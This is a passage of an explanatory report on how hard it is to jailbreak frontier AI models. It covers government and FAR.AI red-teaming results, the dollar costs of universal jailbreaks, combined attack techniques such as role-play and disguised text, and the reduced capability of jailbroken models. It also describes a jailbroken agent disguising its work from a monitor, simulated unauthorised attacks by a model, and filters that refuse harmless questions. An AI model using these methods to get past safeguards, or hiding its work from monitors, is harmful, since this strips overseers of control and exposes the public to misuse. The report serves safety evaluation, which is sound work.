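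OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. Four private red-teaming companies also attacked the models for over a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch. A government team still succeeded in every round, which suggests that many jailbreaks remained undiscovered and that "all known jailbreaks mitigated" is a fairly weak assurance.

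OpenAI's account of its jailbreak testing for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, doesn't include a test by the institute. The institute's September post on Astra covers unauthorised attacks that the model carried out in simulations, not jailbreaks. Four private companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A method had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid while preserving the model's ability to do the task, so the companies may have found weaker methods that didn't count. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits, and the company says it has put mitigations in place. It also retried older hacking jailbreaks on Astra, and none led to a qualifying exploit. This is some evidence that repairs last, although OpenAI doesn't specify whether the institute's jailbreaks were among those it retried.

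The institute also attacked the hacking safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which came out in June. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic lifts some safeguards on Mythos 5 and offers it only to vetted partners, so the question of whether jailbreaks work applies mainly to Fable. Anthropic kept this arrangement in September for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (*System Card* for those models, 2026). In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic concludes from the institute's test, a bug bounty, its own red-teaming and attacks by other outside testers that breaking the hacking safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". This is a developer's overall judgement, not a measured time, so it can't be ranked against the six hours for GPT-5.5. Later in June, Fable 5 was offline over a reported jailbreak, and people still dispute how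 serious it was.

### Does every system break, or have the best become hard to break?

UK AISI's results support the view that safeguards can't be relied on. By the end of 2025, it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and it later found them in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. In February 2026, it showed that an automated technique can generate universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

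The times are also short compared with the length of a real project. If someone needs 80 answers, taking seven hours to find a universal jailbreak adds only about five minutes to each. For a person with the institute's skills, those seven hours are one working day in a project that could take months. Developers can patch a jailbreak once they know about it, but the GPT-5.6 tests show how quickly a good team can find another. Davies says that his team's attacks have become more sophisticated every time defences have improved, and that defenders are "a long way from cracking it".

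There is also good evidence in favour of safeguards. CNAS (2026), a Washington national security think tank, cites an Anthropic defence that testers had red-teamed for more than 1,700 hours by January 2026. They found no universal jailbreak, although they did find narrower ones. GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards took six hours to break, a clear advance on the ten minutes that Davies reported for harms outside biology on a 2025 model. OpenAI concedes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and says it aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort finding them.

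Delaying misuse can be useful. An attacker who spends hours sending suspicious requests gives the developer time to notice and ban the account, a risk that the institute's testers don't face. UK AISI also argues that because the cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly, a dangerous ability will eventually be available in models with poor safeguards or none. Strong safeguards on the leading models delay this, giving governments and companies an "adaptation buffer", the institute's term for time to prepare.

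The published times don't show whether the best systems are still getting slower to break. Breaking them took over seven hours in 2025, six hours for GPT-5.5, and "within hours" for GPT-5.6. These times aren't directly comparable, because the later tests concerned hacking instead of biology and the testers' access varied.

On balance, the evidence indicates that refusals and classifiers delay skilled attackers by hours on particular models and for particular kinds of request, but don't put a dangerous ability out of reach. How much this delay protects the public depends on the alternatives, because attackers can choose which model to attack. If two models could both help with a biological weapon, and experts need five hours to break one and 30 minutes to break the other, a well-informed attacker faces a delay of only 30 minutes. The more careful company's extra work then protects people only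 to the extent that its model can do something the other can't.

### What expert hours mean for less skilled attackers

Most people who might misuse a model are not professional red-teamers. UK AISI expects a novice to take far longer than seven hours to develop a comparable jailbreak. This prediction is plausible, but the closest thing to a measurement is Anthropic's 2025 public challenge, in which only about 1% of the people who got past the first question got past all eight. The participants were volunteers and presumably included many enthusiasts, so the share among ordinary users would probably be even smaller.

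The time an expert needs to find a jailbreak can't be reliably converted into the time a beginner would need. Many beginners would never find the one that took an expert seven hours. Others wouldn't need to search, because they could use a público attack. The expert who broke the earlier system in ten minutes did this, and a beginner who came across the same attack might not have taken much longer. Someone with money could also pay a specialist, so the dollar cost of a jailbreak is as relevant as the hours. Expert time is therefore most informative about a new jailbreak that its discoverer keeps private.

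Even skilled criminals may need longer than the published times, because they can't read the monitor's reasoning or see the classifiers' outputs, and they may lose their accounts partway through. How much longer is unknown, since the institute hasn't published times for the same system with and without privileged access.

A novice with a working jailbreak must still use the answers. UK AISI cautions that a high compliance rate doesn't show whether the answers are correct or whether a beginner could follow them. This caution applies most strongly to biology, where someone must carry out the instructions in a laboratory. It is less reassuring for hacking, because a jailbroken model can do much of the work itself, as GPT-5.6 did when it found and exploited security holes over long tasks.

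## The cost of breaking four leading models in July 2026

In July 2026 FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the 2025 proposal on reporting, ran the same automated attacks on four leading models to try to measure the cost of a jailbreak in dollars instead of expert hours. Its random search found universal jailbreaks for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 at an average cost of under $300, but found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

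### How the test worked

*AI Security Leaderboard*, the project's technical report (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), describes 67 jailbreaking techniques, such as role-play, false claims of authority and ways of disguising text. Most came from published research, code repositories and online forums. The team adapted them because companies tend to patch the exact wording of well-known attacks. Few of the techniques work alone, so each attack combined several. Of the more than 100 million valid combinations, the team tested 1,000 random ones and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together.

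The software tested the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. Half asked for technical information with hardly any harmless use, and half were less technical but openly malicious. Trying every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the software first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If at least half worked, it tried 24 more, and if at least half worked again, it tried all 72. An attack counted as universal in a domain if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72. The whole exercise took several hundred thousand prompts.

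Some models are trained to respond to a dangerous request with a polite, harmless answer, which a crude test would count as compliance. FAR.AI counted an attack as successful only if three automated graders agreed that the answer complied, stayed on topic and contained enough of the harmful details on a checklist. The team checked the graders against human labels for 600 answers and found that the graders wrongly passed 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

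FAR.AI's counts of jailbreaks are therefore probably too low, especially in biology, where the graders missed a third of the real successes. If they missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that always worked would score about 67% and fail the 75% test. The misses probably aren't spread that evenly, since the graders found ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the grading errors make it less reassuring that FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreaks on the four main models.

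### Similar default results, very different attacked ones

FAR.AI also ran a default test, in which it put each request to each model ten times without a jailbreak. It counted a request as answered if any of the ten attempts produced a harmful answer.

| Model | Plain requests answered, out of 360 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks |
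|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol did equally well on the default test, each answering one request out of 360. Under attack, 249 universal jailbreaks worked on Gemini and none worked on Sol. A buyer or regulator who saw only the default results could not have known about this difference.

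None of the models answered openly malicious requests in the default test, but jailbreaks worked on those requests almost as well as on the technical ones, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave. Gleave's charitable explanation is that developers don't bother to defend against openly malicious requests because an attacker can just rephrase them.

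FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for both Grok and Gemini in every domain except biology. Both companies had filters that blocked most plain biology requests before the model could answer (81–83% for Grok and 97–100% for Gemini), but those filters blocked none of the hacking requests. Gleave says that companies started with biology, partly because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and that dangerous questions are harder to separate from legitimate ones in chemistry. Anthropic's filters blocked every plain request in all five domains. Such filters don't fully explain the results, though, because OpenAI's blocked fewer than 3% of the plain chemistry requests and FAR.AI still found no universal chemistry jailbreak for Sol.

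### Where the dollar figures come from

The best-known figures are averages. FAR.AI divided what it had spent on a model's random search by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which gave $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For hacking alone, the figure for Grok was $24. The launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates the result when it describes $58 as enough to get harmful information out of Grok in every domain tested. The $58 was the average cost of a jailbreak that was universal in at least one domain, and none was universal in biology.

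An average of this kind also treats ten variations on one trick as ten separate discoveries. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak. This attacker takes attacks from the pool in random order, tries each on eight requests, tests the promising ones on up to 103, and stops at the first that proves universal. A sample of 103 is large enough to distinguish a true success rate of 85% from one of 75% with reasonable confidence. The expected cost is

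*cost = c × (8 + 95s) × r / w*

where *c* is the average price of one request, *s* is the share of attacks that pass the first check, *w* is the share that pass both checks, and *r* is a correction that increases the cost when the successful attacks are near-duplicates.

As an invented example, suppose a request costs 5 cents, one attack in ten passes the first check, and one in fifty passes both. Each attack then takes 17.5 requests on average, and the attacker has to try about 50 attacks, for a total of about $44. If the successful attacks are so similar that *r* is 2, the total rises to about $88.

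By this method, a universal jailbreak for Grok costs $102 in chemistry, $136 for radiological and nuclear requests, $164 for explosives and $206 for hacking. Gemini's costs range from $307 to $581. Grok's hacking figure is almost nine times the advertised $24 and is a better guide to what an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would pay for a first success. Skipping the cheap first check would raise the costs to $719–954 for Grok and $1,900–6,200 for Gemini. Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini, when FAR.AI varied its other assumptions.

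For Fable 5 and Sol, *w* was zero, so the formula would have given an infinite cost. FAR.AI used a statistical limit instead. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in every thousand would work. An attacker would then have to try more than 330 on average to find one that works, which FAR.AI estimates would cost at least $14,200.

This limit depends on how many attacks FAR.AI tried. Ten times as many failed attempts would have raised it about tenfold without making the models any safer. The figure is the same for both models, and for biology on Grok and Gemini, so it can't show which of them is hardest to break. It is also consistent with as many as 300,000 undiscovered jailbreaks, which is three in a thousand of 100 million combinations. The limit applies to the average cost, so some attackers could succeed for much less. If the true average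 were $14,200, about one attacker in ten would succeed after spending $1,420 or less.

FAR.AI's claim that costs varied "over a hundredfold" compares the simple $58 average with the $14,200 limit from the second method. When the second method is used for both figures, the gap between Grok and the two strongest models is at least 139-fold in chemistry and 69-fold in hacking. The gap between Gemini and those two models is at least 24-fold to 46-fold, depending on the domain. These gaps are still large, but they don't establish a difference of "over a hundredfold" in every domain.

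All these figures cover only the fees for using the models, for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They exclude the labour of building such a toolkit and the cost of replacing banned accounts. Timm and colleagues say that for attackers without the toolkit, the estimates are useful for comparing models but not as actual prices.

### What expert and adaptive attacks change

On Grok, 77% of the red-teamer's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random attacks. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. Someone with the same knowledge could expect to break Grok on the first or second try. The red-teamer hadn't tailored the attacks to any particular model, so a specialist who tailored them might do better still.

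None of the 500 was universal on Fable 5 or Sol, but FAR.AI had deliberately left out adaptive attacks, in which a person or program changes the approach in response to each refusal. These work better against strong defences but cost more to run. For example, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, while the UK AI Security Institute's experts had broken its hacking safeguards in six hours, although OpenAI then changed those safeguards.

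Gleave thinks a determined expert would need weeks to break Anthropic's or OpenAI's best models. That is much longer than the institute's testers took, perhaps because they had privileged access. Either way, FAR.AI's result for the two strongest models mainly applies to attackers who use known techniques without adapting them.

That same month, Pliny, an independent jailbreaker, claimed to have a technique that works on all models. Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed it. FAR.AI's results can't settle the matter because its collection was mostly adapted public methods and would have missed a new private one. To check the claim, someone would need to run the technique on a fixed set of requests for each model and grade the answers, as FAR.AI did with its own attacks. Publishing the technique would make that possible, but would also give it to attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026)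 argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks, so even a real discovery could remain unconfirmed.

### The Minimal Standard and developers' replies

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which says that no known or easily discovered version of these attacks should reliably get a model to help with mass-casualty weapons or hacking. Passing doesn't make a model secure, but FAR.AI regards failure as proof that the model's safeguards are behind the state of the art, since other companies' models already withstand the same attacks. FAR.AI recommends that developers monitor the model's reasoning and internal signals, filter requests and answers independently, train the model to prioritize the developer's instructions over the user's, and test combinations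 of attacks.

The comparison with Fable 5 and Sol supports FAR.AI's view that the weaknesses are fixable. Gleave, who spent a decade mostly convinced that this kind of robustness was unachievable, now believes defenders have the advantage when an attacker needs long, detailed help with something clearly harmful. The attacker has to keep the model cooperating for thousands of words without triggering any monitor. Gleave is less hopeful about requests with both good and bad uses.

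But a fix may take a while. FAR.AI says that companies can meet the standard "simply" by adopting defences that others have described publicly, yet it attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. Strong filters can also catch harmless questions, which the leaderboard doesn't measure. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it classed this as biology and passed him to a weaker model. A model that refused everything would top FAR.AI's ranking. The safety index of 56 models in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) avoids this by also giving credit for answering harmless requests.

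Before publication, FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted report so that they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. Gleave says, without naming companies, that developers react very differently to serious universal jailbreaks. One replied that fixing the problem was "not on our roadmap", while another treated the same kind of finding as a top priority.

FAR.AI promised to add major new models as they came out, along with a section on open-weight models, but it doesn't seem to have announced any later results. The four models in the July ranking no longer represent what is on the market. Newer figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, the chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released a day later,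 it was 5.7% and 6.2%. Google's model was still the easier of the two to break, though these figures don't show whether a reusable jailbreak exists for either model.

### Default and attacked tests across many models

Broader surveys also show that a model can score well by default and still have weak defences, as in FAR.AI's table. *ForesightSafety Bench*, the source of the 45.33% result for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale under attack, tested 22 models with and without five kinds of jailbreak. Meta's Llama models looked robust by default, but their rates of harmful answers to basic content-safety requests rose several-fold or more under attack. Claude models stayed robust, and some gave fewer harmful answers when attacked, perhaps because the attacks made the bad intent more obvious.

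Concordia AI, which monitors models from 15 developers around the world, found similar differences in late 2025. In a test using 31 jailbreak methods, where higher scores mean stronger safeguards, only 40% of the models scored above 80, and a fifth scored below 60. Claude and GPT were the only families that consistently scored above 80. The *jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* from MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, defines a "Resilience Gap" based on how much worse a system does under well-known jailbreaks than in an ordinary safety test.

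These surveys broadly agree with FAR.AI about which companies' models resist attacks best, but their percentages can't be compared directly, partly because they count different things. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but about a quarter of the 4,508 participants broke a model at least once. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. FAR.AI's 75% threshold is much harder to meet than a single success.

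Results also depend on which attacks are used. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers at the technology company Cisco got biological-weapons information from major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%. Two days later, FAR.AI reported no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models it tested. Both results can be true, because persistent questioning may get a model to answer many individual requests even if no single fixed attack works on three quarters of them.

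Graders also disagree about what counts as harmful, and a single answer may not be typical of a model's answers. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, sampled many answers to the same requests from three models. They found that a model that gave a safe-looking answer could still have had a substantial chance of giving a harmful one if its reply had started differently. They also found that the strongest attack on an undefended model wasn't necessarily the strongest once a defence had adapted, so a ranking of attacks from one study may not hold in another.

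Finally, studies differ in the systems they test. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, but runs open-weight models without safety classifiers, as a motivated attacker would. Another study might add classifiers to the same open-weight model and get a much better result. Developers can also change their safeguards after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests with the same 542 biology prompts. In early November, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57%. Two careful studies of that model a week apart could have reached different conclusions about how restrictive it was.

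### Do attackers go to the weakest model?

FAR.AI argues that everyone's safety depends heavily on the least protected frontier model available, because attackers can switch models. Its own researchers similarly used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to write many of the harmful test requests. They used other open-weight models to rate the requests because closed models often refused.

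The argument is strongest when the easily broken model is about as capable as the well-defended one. The UK AI Security Institute found only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks, so this can easily happen. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were their companies' flagship models when FAR.AI tested them, and most people would have expected them to be of some use to an attacker.

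But the most weakly defended model may also be less capable. Suppose a well-defended model would raise an attacker's chance of success by five percentage points, and an easily broken one by two. Good safeguards on the first model then still prevent the extra three points, even if every attacker switches to the second. The risk therefore depends on the most capable model an attacker can break, which differs between domains. In hacking, Grok and Gemini were both available to anyone with a few hundred dollars and the right tools. In biology, FAR.AI found no easy alternative among the four models it attacked. Gleave expects that if every American company adopted the best safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models.

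FAR.AI didn't measure how much help the jailbroken models gave. Its graders checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. Timm and colleagues doubt that any loss of ability under a jailbreak would change the ranking of safeguards, because the differences were so large. That seems right, but estimating how much harm an attacker could do with Grok or Gemini would also require knowing how capable each model remains after a jailbreak.

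## How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

A jailbroken model can give a detailed, relevant answer that is wrong, and a person without expertise may not notice. If jailbreaks made models much less able, jailbreaking a safeguarded model and checking whether its answers were correct would give a lower and more accurate estimate of risk than testing the model without safeguards. If jailbreaks barely reduce ability, the score without safeguards already shows what a successful attacker would get, and a developer has no reason to discount it.

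Early research suggested that jailbreaking often made models much less capable. As late as February 2026, Anthropic cited this loss of ability among its reasons for rating the risk from biological weapons as very low. Three months later, Anthropic researchers advised developers to stop relying on it.

### Early measurements of the jailbreak tax

Lost ability is hard to measure on dangerous questions, because few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round this by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models to decline school mathematics or biology, jailbroke them, and compared their answers with those of the original models. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded mathematics problems to mention bombs or drugs, so that the model's existing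 refusal training would reject them. They defined the loss as

*jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy*

where jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions that the model answered.

Of the eight attacks tested, the worst cut accuracy on mathematics by up to 92%, while a few barely reduced it. An attack's success rate did not predict how much accuracy fell. On the reworded problems, some attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. In one example, a jailbroken model worked through a puzzle about drug shipments in convincing detail but got 7 kilograms when the correct answer was 20. Larger models did no better. Llama 3.1 405B lost about as much accuracy as much smaller versions of the model.

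Anthropic also had evidence from harmful questions, from the 2025 public challenge on chemical weapons. Graders scored each answer by how many important details it contained. According to Anthropic's safeguards report, passing jailbroken answers scored lower than a helpful-only model's answers on seven of the eight questions, and about 30% lower overall. The real loss is probably smaller, because participants moved on as soon as they had a passing answer.

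In a small trial described in the same report, Anthropic gave 24 novices with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a helpful-only model, and eight had a safeguarded model with a jailbreak built by an expert. The helpful-only group wrote significantly better plans than the other two. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet-only group, even though Anthropic gave them an extra day because of technical problems. For these novices, the jailbreak seems to have removed most of the model's usefulness. But with only eight people per group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbroken model, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would reduce a model's usefulness as much.

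In later tests at Anthropic, some jailbreaks also lowered a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a hard subset of the GPQA science questions, from 74% to as little as 32%. Others did much less damage, which worried the company because it suggested that attackers could find methods that preserved more of the model's ability.

### The May 2026 study

Zhu and colleagues tested that possibility on five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which was then among Anthropic's strongest. They used 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers who had been attacking Anthropic's real defences. Nineteen disguised the text of the request.

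The researchers applied each jailbreak to five sets of multiple-choice questions: GPQA Diamond, the biology part of WMDP, and one test each on virology, laboratory protocols and DNA cloning. The questions were harmless, so a model would normally answer them without a jailbreak, and those answers gave the researchers a baseline.

Zhu and colleagues asked every question in ten ways, because an attacker wouldn't settle for a badly phrased request. Some ways asked for the answer directly, and others told the model to reason at length or criticize its own work. For each jailbreak and each set of questions, they kept the best score of the ten, and they did the same for the baseline. No single way was best more than about a fifth of the time, so using only one would have made jailbroken models look weaker than they were.

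They calculated relative loss as

*relative loss = 1 − (jailbroken accuracy / baseline accuracy)*

On GPQA Diamond, Haiku 4.5 answered 64.6% of questions correctly without a jailbreak and 39.1% on average with one. It lost 25.5 percentage points, and 25.5 is 39.5% of 64.6, so the relative loss was 39.5%. The averages across all five tests, worked out from the scores in the paper, are as follows:

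| Model | Baseline score | Jailbroken score | Loss in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 20.4 | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 16.0 | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 12.8 | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 9.2 | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 8.9 | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.1 | 7.7% |

The "maximum thinking" setting lets the model reason for as long as possible before it answers. The losses of 20.4 and 7.1 points appear with a percent sign in the paper's introduction, which makes them easy to confuse with the relative losses of 33.1% and 7.7%.

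Zhu and colleagues got the 7.7% in the last row by calculating the relative loss for each test and then averaging the five results. Dividing the average loss by the average baseline (7.1 points out of 83.6) gives 8.5%. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the largest loss in points came on the test with the highest baseline.

Jailbreaking lowered Opus 4.6's score on the cloning test from 97.0% to 73.2% at maximum thinking, which accounts for two thirds of all the points it lost at that setting. The average relative loss on the other four tests was only 3.5%, with no loss on the protocol questions. The cloning test seems to have just 33 questions. If so, 97.0% means 32 correct answers, and the true baseline could be as low as 84%. It would still be a mistake to dismiss the result as noise. The extra thinking raised the cloning score by 21 points without a jailbreak, but by only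 about 10 with one. Planning a cloning experiment also takes many dependent steps, so it resembles a real laboratory project more than recalling a fact does.

For a risk rating, a jailbroken model's score matters more than how far the jailbreak lowered it. At maximum thinking, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 beat an ordinary Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests. If a developer had judged Sonnet 4.5 dangerous enough to need strong safeguards, Opus 4.6 would still have been a concern after a jailbreak.

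### Why stronger models lose less

Weaker models often failed before they started on the scientific problem. Zhu and colleagues read transcripts from three of the models and found that Haiku 4.5 couldn't understand some disguised questions that Opus 4.5 read correctly. With jailbreaks that didn't disguise the text, most of the loss in ability had already disappeared by Sonnet 4. Models also tended to lose more ability when a jailbreak added more text to the prompt.

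The result appears to contradict Nikolić and colleagues, who found that larger models lost as much ability as smaller ones. The two teams used different attacks, which probably explains part of the disagreement. In the earlier study, some of the attacks that reduced ability most used another AI to rewrite the prompt. If the rewriting garbles the question, a more capable model can't recover what is missing, although the researchers also tried versions that told the rewriter not to change the question. All 28 jailbreaks in the later study followed fixed templates, so a model that could decode the prompt could recover the whole question. The earlier study's 70B and 405B Llama models were also close in ability before jailbreaking, scoring 93.9% and 95.1% on school mathematics.

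Multiple-choice scores understate how much more ability weak models lose to jailbreaking than strong ones, because guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. On WMDP's biology questions, Haiku 4.5 fell from 82.2% to 55.1% when jailbroken, a relative loss of 33%. If only the part of each score above 25% counts as ability, the loss is 47%. For Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, the same correction raises the loss only from about 2% to 3%.

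Averaged over all the models, the relative loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP's biology questions. GPQA Diamond requires much more reasoning. Telling the models to reason before answering raised their baseline scores by about 25 points on GPQA Diamond and by 1 point on WMDP. Zhu and colleagues suggest that handling a complicated jailbreak uses some of the capacity a model needs for reasoning, and that small mistakes then compound. They didn't test this explanation, and they call the pattern suggestive because it rests on five sets of questions that also differ in other ways. Nikolić and colleagues found no such pattern when they compared easy and hard mathematics problems.

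### The strongest attack cost about 2%

An average over 28 jailbreaks is a poor guide to how much of a model's ability a capable attacker could use, because most of the 28 no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers. An attacker needs only one jailbreak that gets past them, and will prefer one that leaves the model's ability intact.

The strongest jailbreak was the automated technique that the UK AI Security Institute published in February. It reduced Opus 4.6's scores by about 2% at maximum thinking. Zhu and colleagues also tested it with 25 harmful biology requests on the three models that Anthropic protected with classifiers. Depending on the model, 92–100% of the requests got past the classifier, and the loss of ability stayed below 5%. The next-best jailbreak got 84% of the requests through on two of the models and reduced ability by 10–14%. Some elaborate disguises also got through often,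 but they reduced the model's ability by about a third.

The researchers compared 135 variants of the strongest attack on Sonnet 4.5 and did not find the trade-off defenders might hope for, in which attacks that are better at fooling the classifier also do more damage to the model.

These results undermine the older view more than the falling average does. A developer could reasonably count the loss of ability as protection only if every successful jailbreak seriously damaged the model's ability, so one widely usable method that does hardly any damage is enough to defeat the argument. The technique takes skill and computing to run, which makes an attacker less likely to have it, but a risk estimate already counts the chance of obtaining a jailbreak separately.

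### Agents may lose much more

In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues report a preliminary test of jailbreaks on an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as web search. The agent, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6, attempted 30 open-ended biology tasks and scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. With nine of the jailbreaks, its score fell by 40% on average, or about 23 points. The relative loss ranged from under 2% for the mildest jailbreak to 76% for the most damaging.

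Small losses on single questions could add up to a large one over a long task. Suppose a project takes 30 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. If any mistake ruins the project, it succeeds 21% of the time. A relative loss of 7.7% lowers the chance for each step to about 88%, and the project then succeeds only 2% of the time. Even a loss of 2% per step would nearly halve the chance of success, to 12%. In real projects, a mistake is less likely to be fatal because the model or the user can catch it and try again, though a novice would catch fewer mistakes.

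The 40% figure is uncertain, though. The researchers wanted the agent to disguise its work throughout so that a monitor wouldn't notice what it was doing. With the jailbreaks that relied on disguise, the agent stayed disguised in only 28–77% of its turns. An agent that always did so might have performed worse, and a monitor would probably have stopped the one they tested. But the researchers had adapted jailbreaks designed for single questions, and an attacker who designed one for agents could probably preserve more ability. The strongest attack reduced ability far more on agent tasks than on single questions, but Zhu and colleagues think this was because part of its wording displaced the agent's instructions, which an attacker could fix.

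Other evidence on agents points to smaller losses. In *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) gave models from five developers simulated tools and 110 malicious tasks, such as ordering a forged passport, along with harmless versions of the same tasks. One simple jailbreak made many of the models cooperate. On the tasks it didn't refuse, a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9%, compared with 82% on the harmless versions. GPT-4o scored 84.2%, compared with 89.9%. But the tasks were fairly easy, with two to eight tools each, and the jailbreak didn't require the agent to hide its work.

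The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 are more recent than those in *AgentHarm* and closer to real misuse. Some of them did not seem to reduce the model's ability on long hacking tasks. The institute gave no figure for any loss, so this is an expert impression, but it comes from a stronger model and harder tasks. Together, these results suggest that some jailbreaks severely weaken agents and others barely affect them, so a developer can't assume that an attacker will be limited to jailbreaks that weaken the model.

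### Whether a safety case can count on lost ability

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the loss of ability from jailbreaking "is not a reliable component of safety cases for frontier models". They would let a developer count it only after testing the particular combination of model, jailbreak and task.

The evidence comes from a single family of models, made by the researchers' own employer. The researchers expect the trend to hold for other families, but no one seems to have repeated the study on another developer's models. The closest outside support is the UK AI Security Institute's finding that its own jailbreaks reduced accuracy only slightly. The Claude models in the study are also several releases old. If the trend has continued, current models lose even less ability when jailbroken.

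A more serious weakness of the study of Claude models is its use of harmless questions. A jailbreak can lower accuracy on such questions only by confusing or distracting the model, but a model given a harmful request may also comply half-heartedly. Andriushchenko and colleagues saw GPT-4o begin a malicious task and then write a post discouraging self-harm when the user had asked for one encouraging it. The Claude study couldn't detect losses of this kind. Its multiple-choice questions are also easier than the open-ended advice an attacker would want, because the model only has to recognize the right answer in a list, which an attacker couldn't provide. In five of the ten ways of asking, the model received the answer options in plain text after it had finished reasoning, and one of those five most often gave Opus 4.6 its best score at maximum thinking.

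So the 7.7% and 2% figures could be too low for real misuse. Anthropic's trial with novices came much closer to measuring the real danger, and in that trial the jailbreak eliminated the model's advantage over internet search. Repeating it with a current model and the strongest known jailbreak would give better evidence than any number of multiple-choice questions, but nobody seems to have published such a trial.

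The advice is still right, because a developer gains little by counting on the loss and could be badly wrong. In the simple product for residual risk, lowering the share of ability retained from 90% to 60% reduces the estimate by a third, whereas the public release of a jailbreak raised it twentyfold. The loss would matter more if it kept novices from finishing a long project, as it may have in the 2025 trial, but a developer would have to show this for the jailbreak the attacker actually uses. Developers can measure the loss of ability caused by jailbreaks they know about, but they normally patch those. They can't measure it for a jailbreak they haven't found, so the unsafeguarded score is the best available estimate of the ability an attacker would get from it.

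## Open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers can run the model without classifiers or monitoring and train away its refusals, so they don't need a jailbreak. A test without safeguards therefore shows what any competent user can already get from an open-weight model, whereas for a closed model it shows what would happen if the safeguards failed.

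In the invented example of residual risk, publishing the weights would raise the estimate from 0.045 extra successful attacks a year to about two, the same as for a model with no safeguards. Improving the model's refusals would hardly lower this new estimate.

The release is also permanent. UK AISI's July 2026 post *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that developers can no longer withdraw the model or improve its safeguards, because people can keep and share their copies. A rating therefore has to allow for tools and training methods that don't exist yet.

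Many people use open-weight models through a company's servers, and that company can add its own filters. These filters stop only attackers who don't bother to download the model or find a less careful host.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

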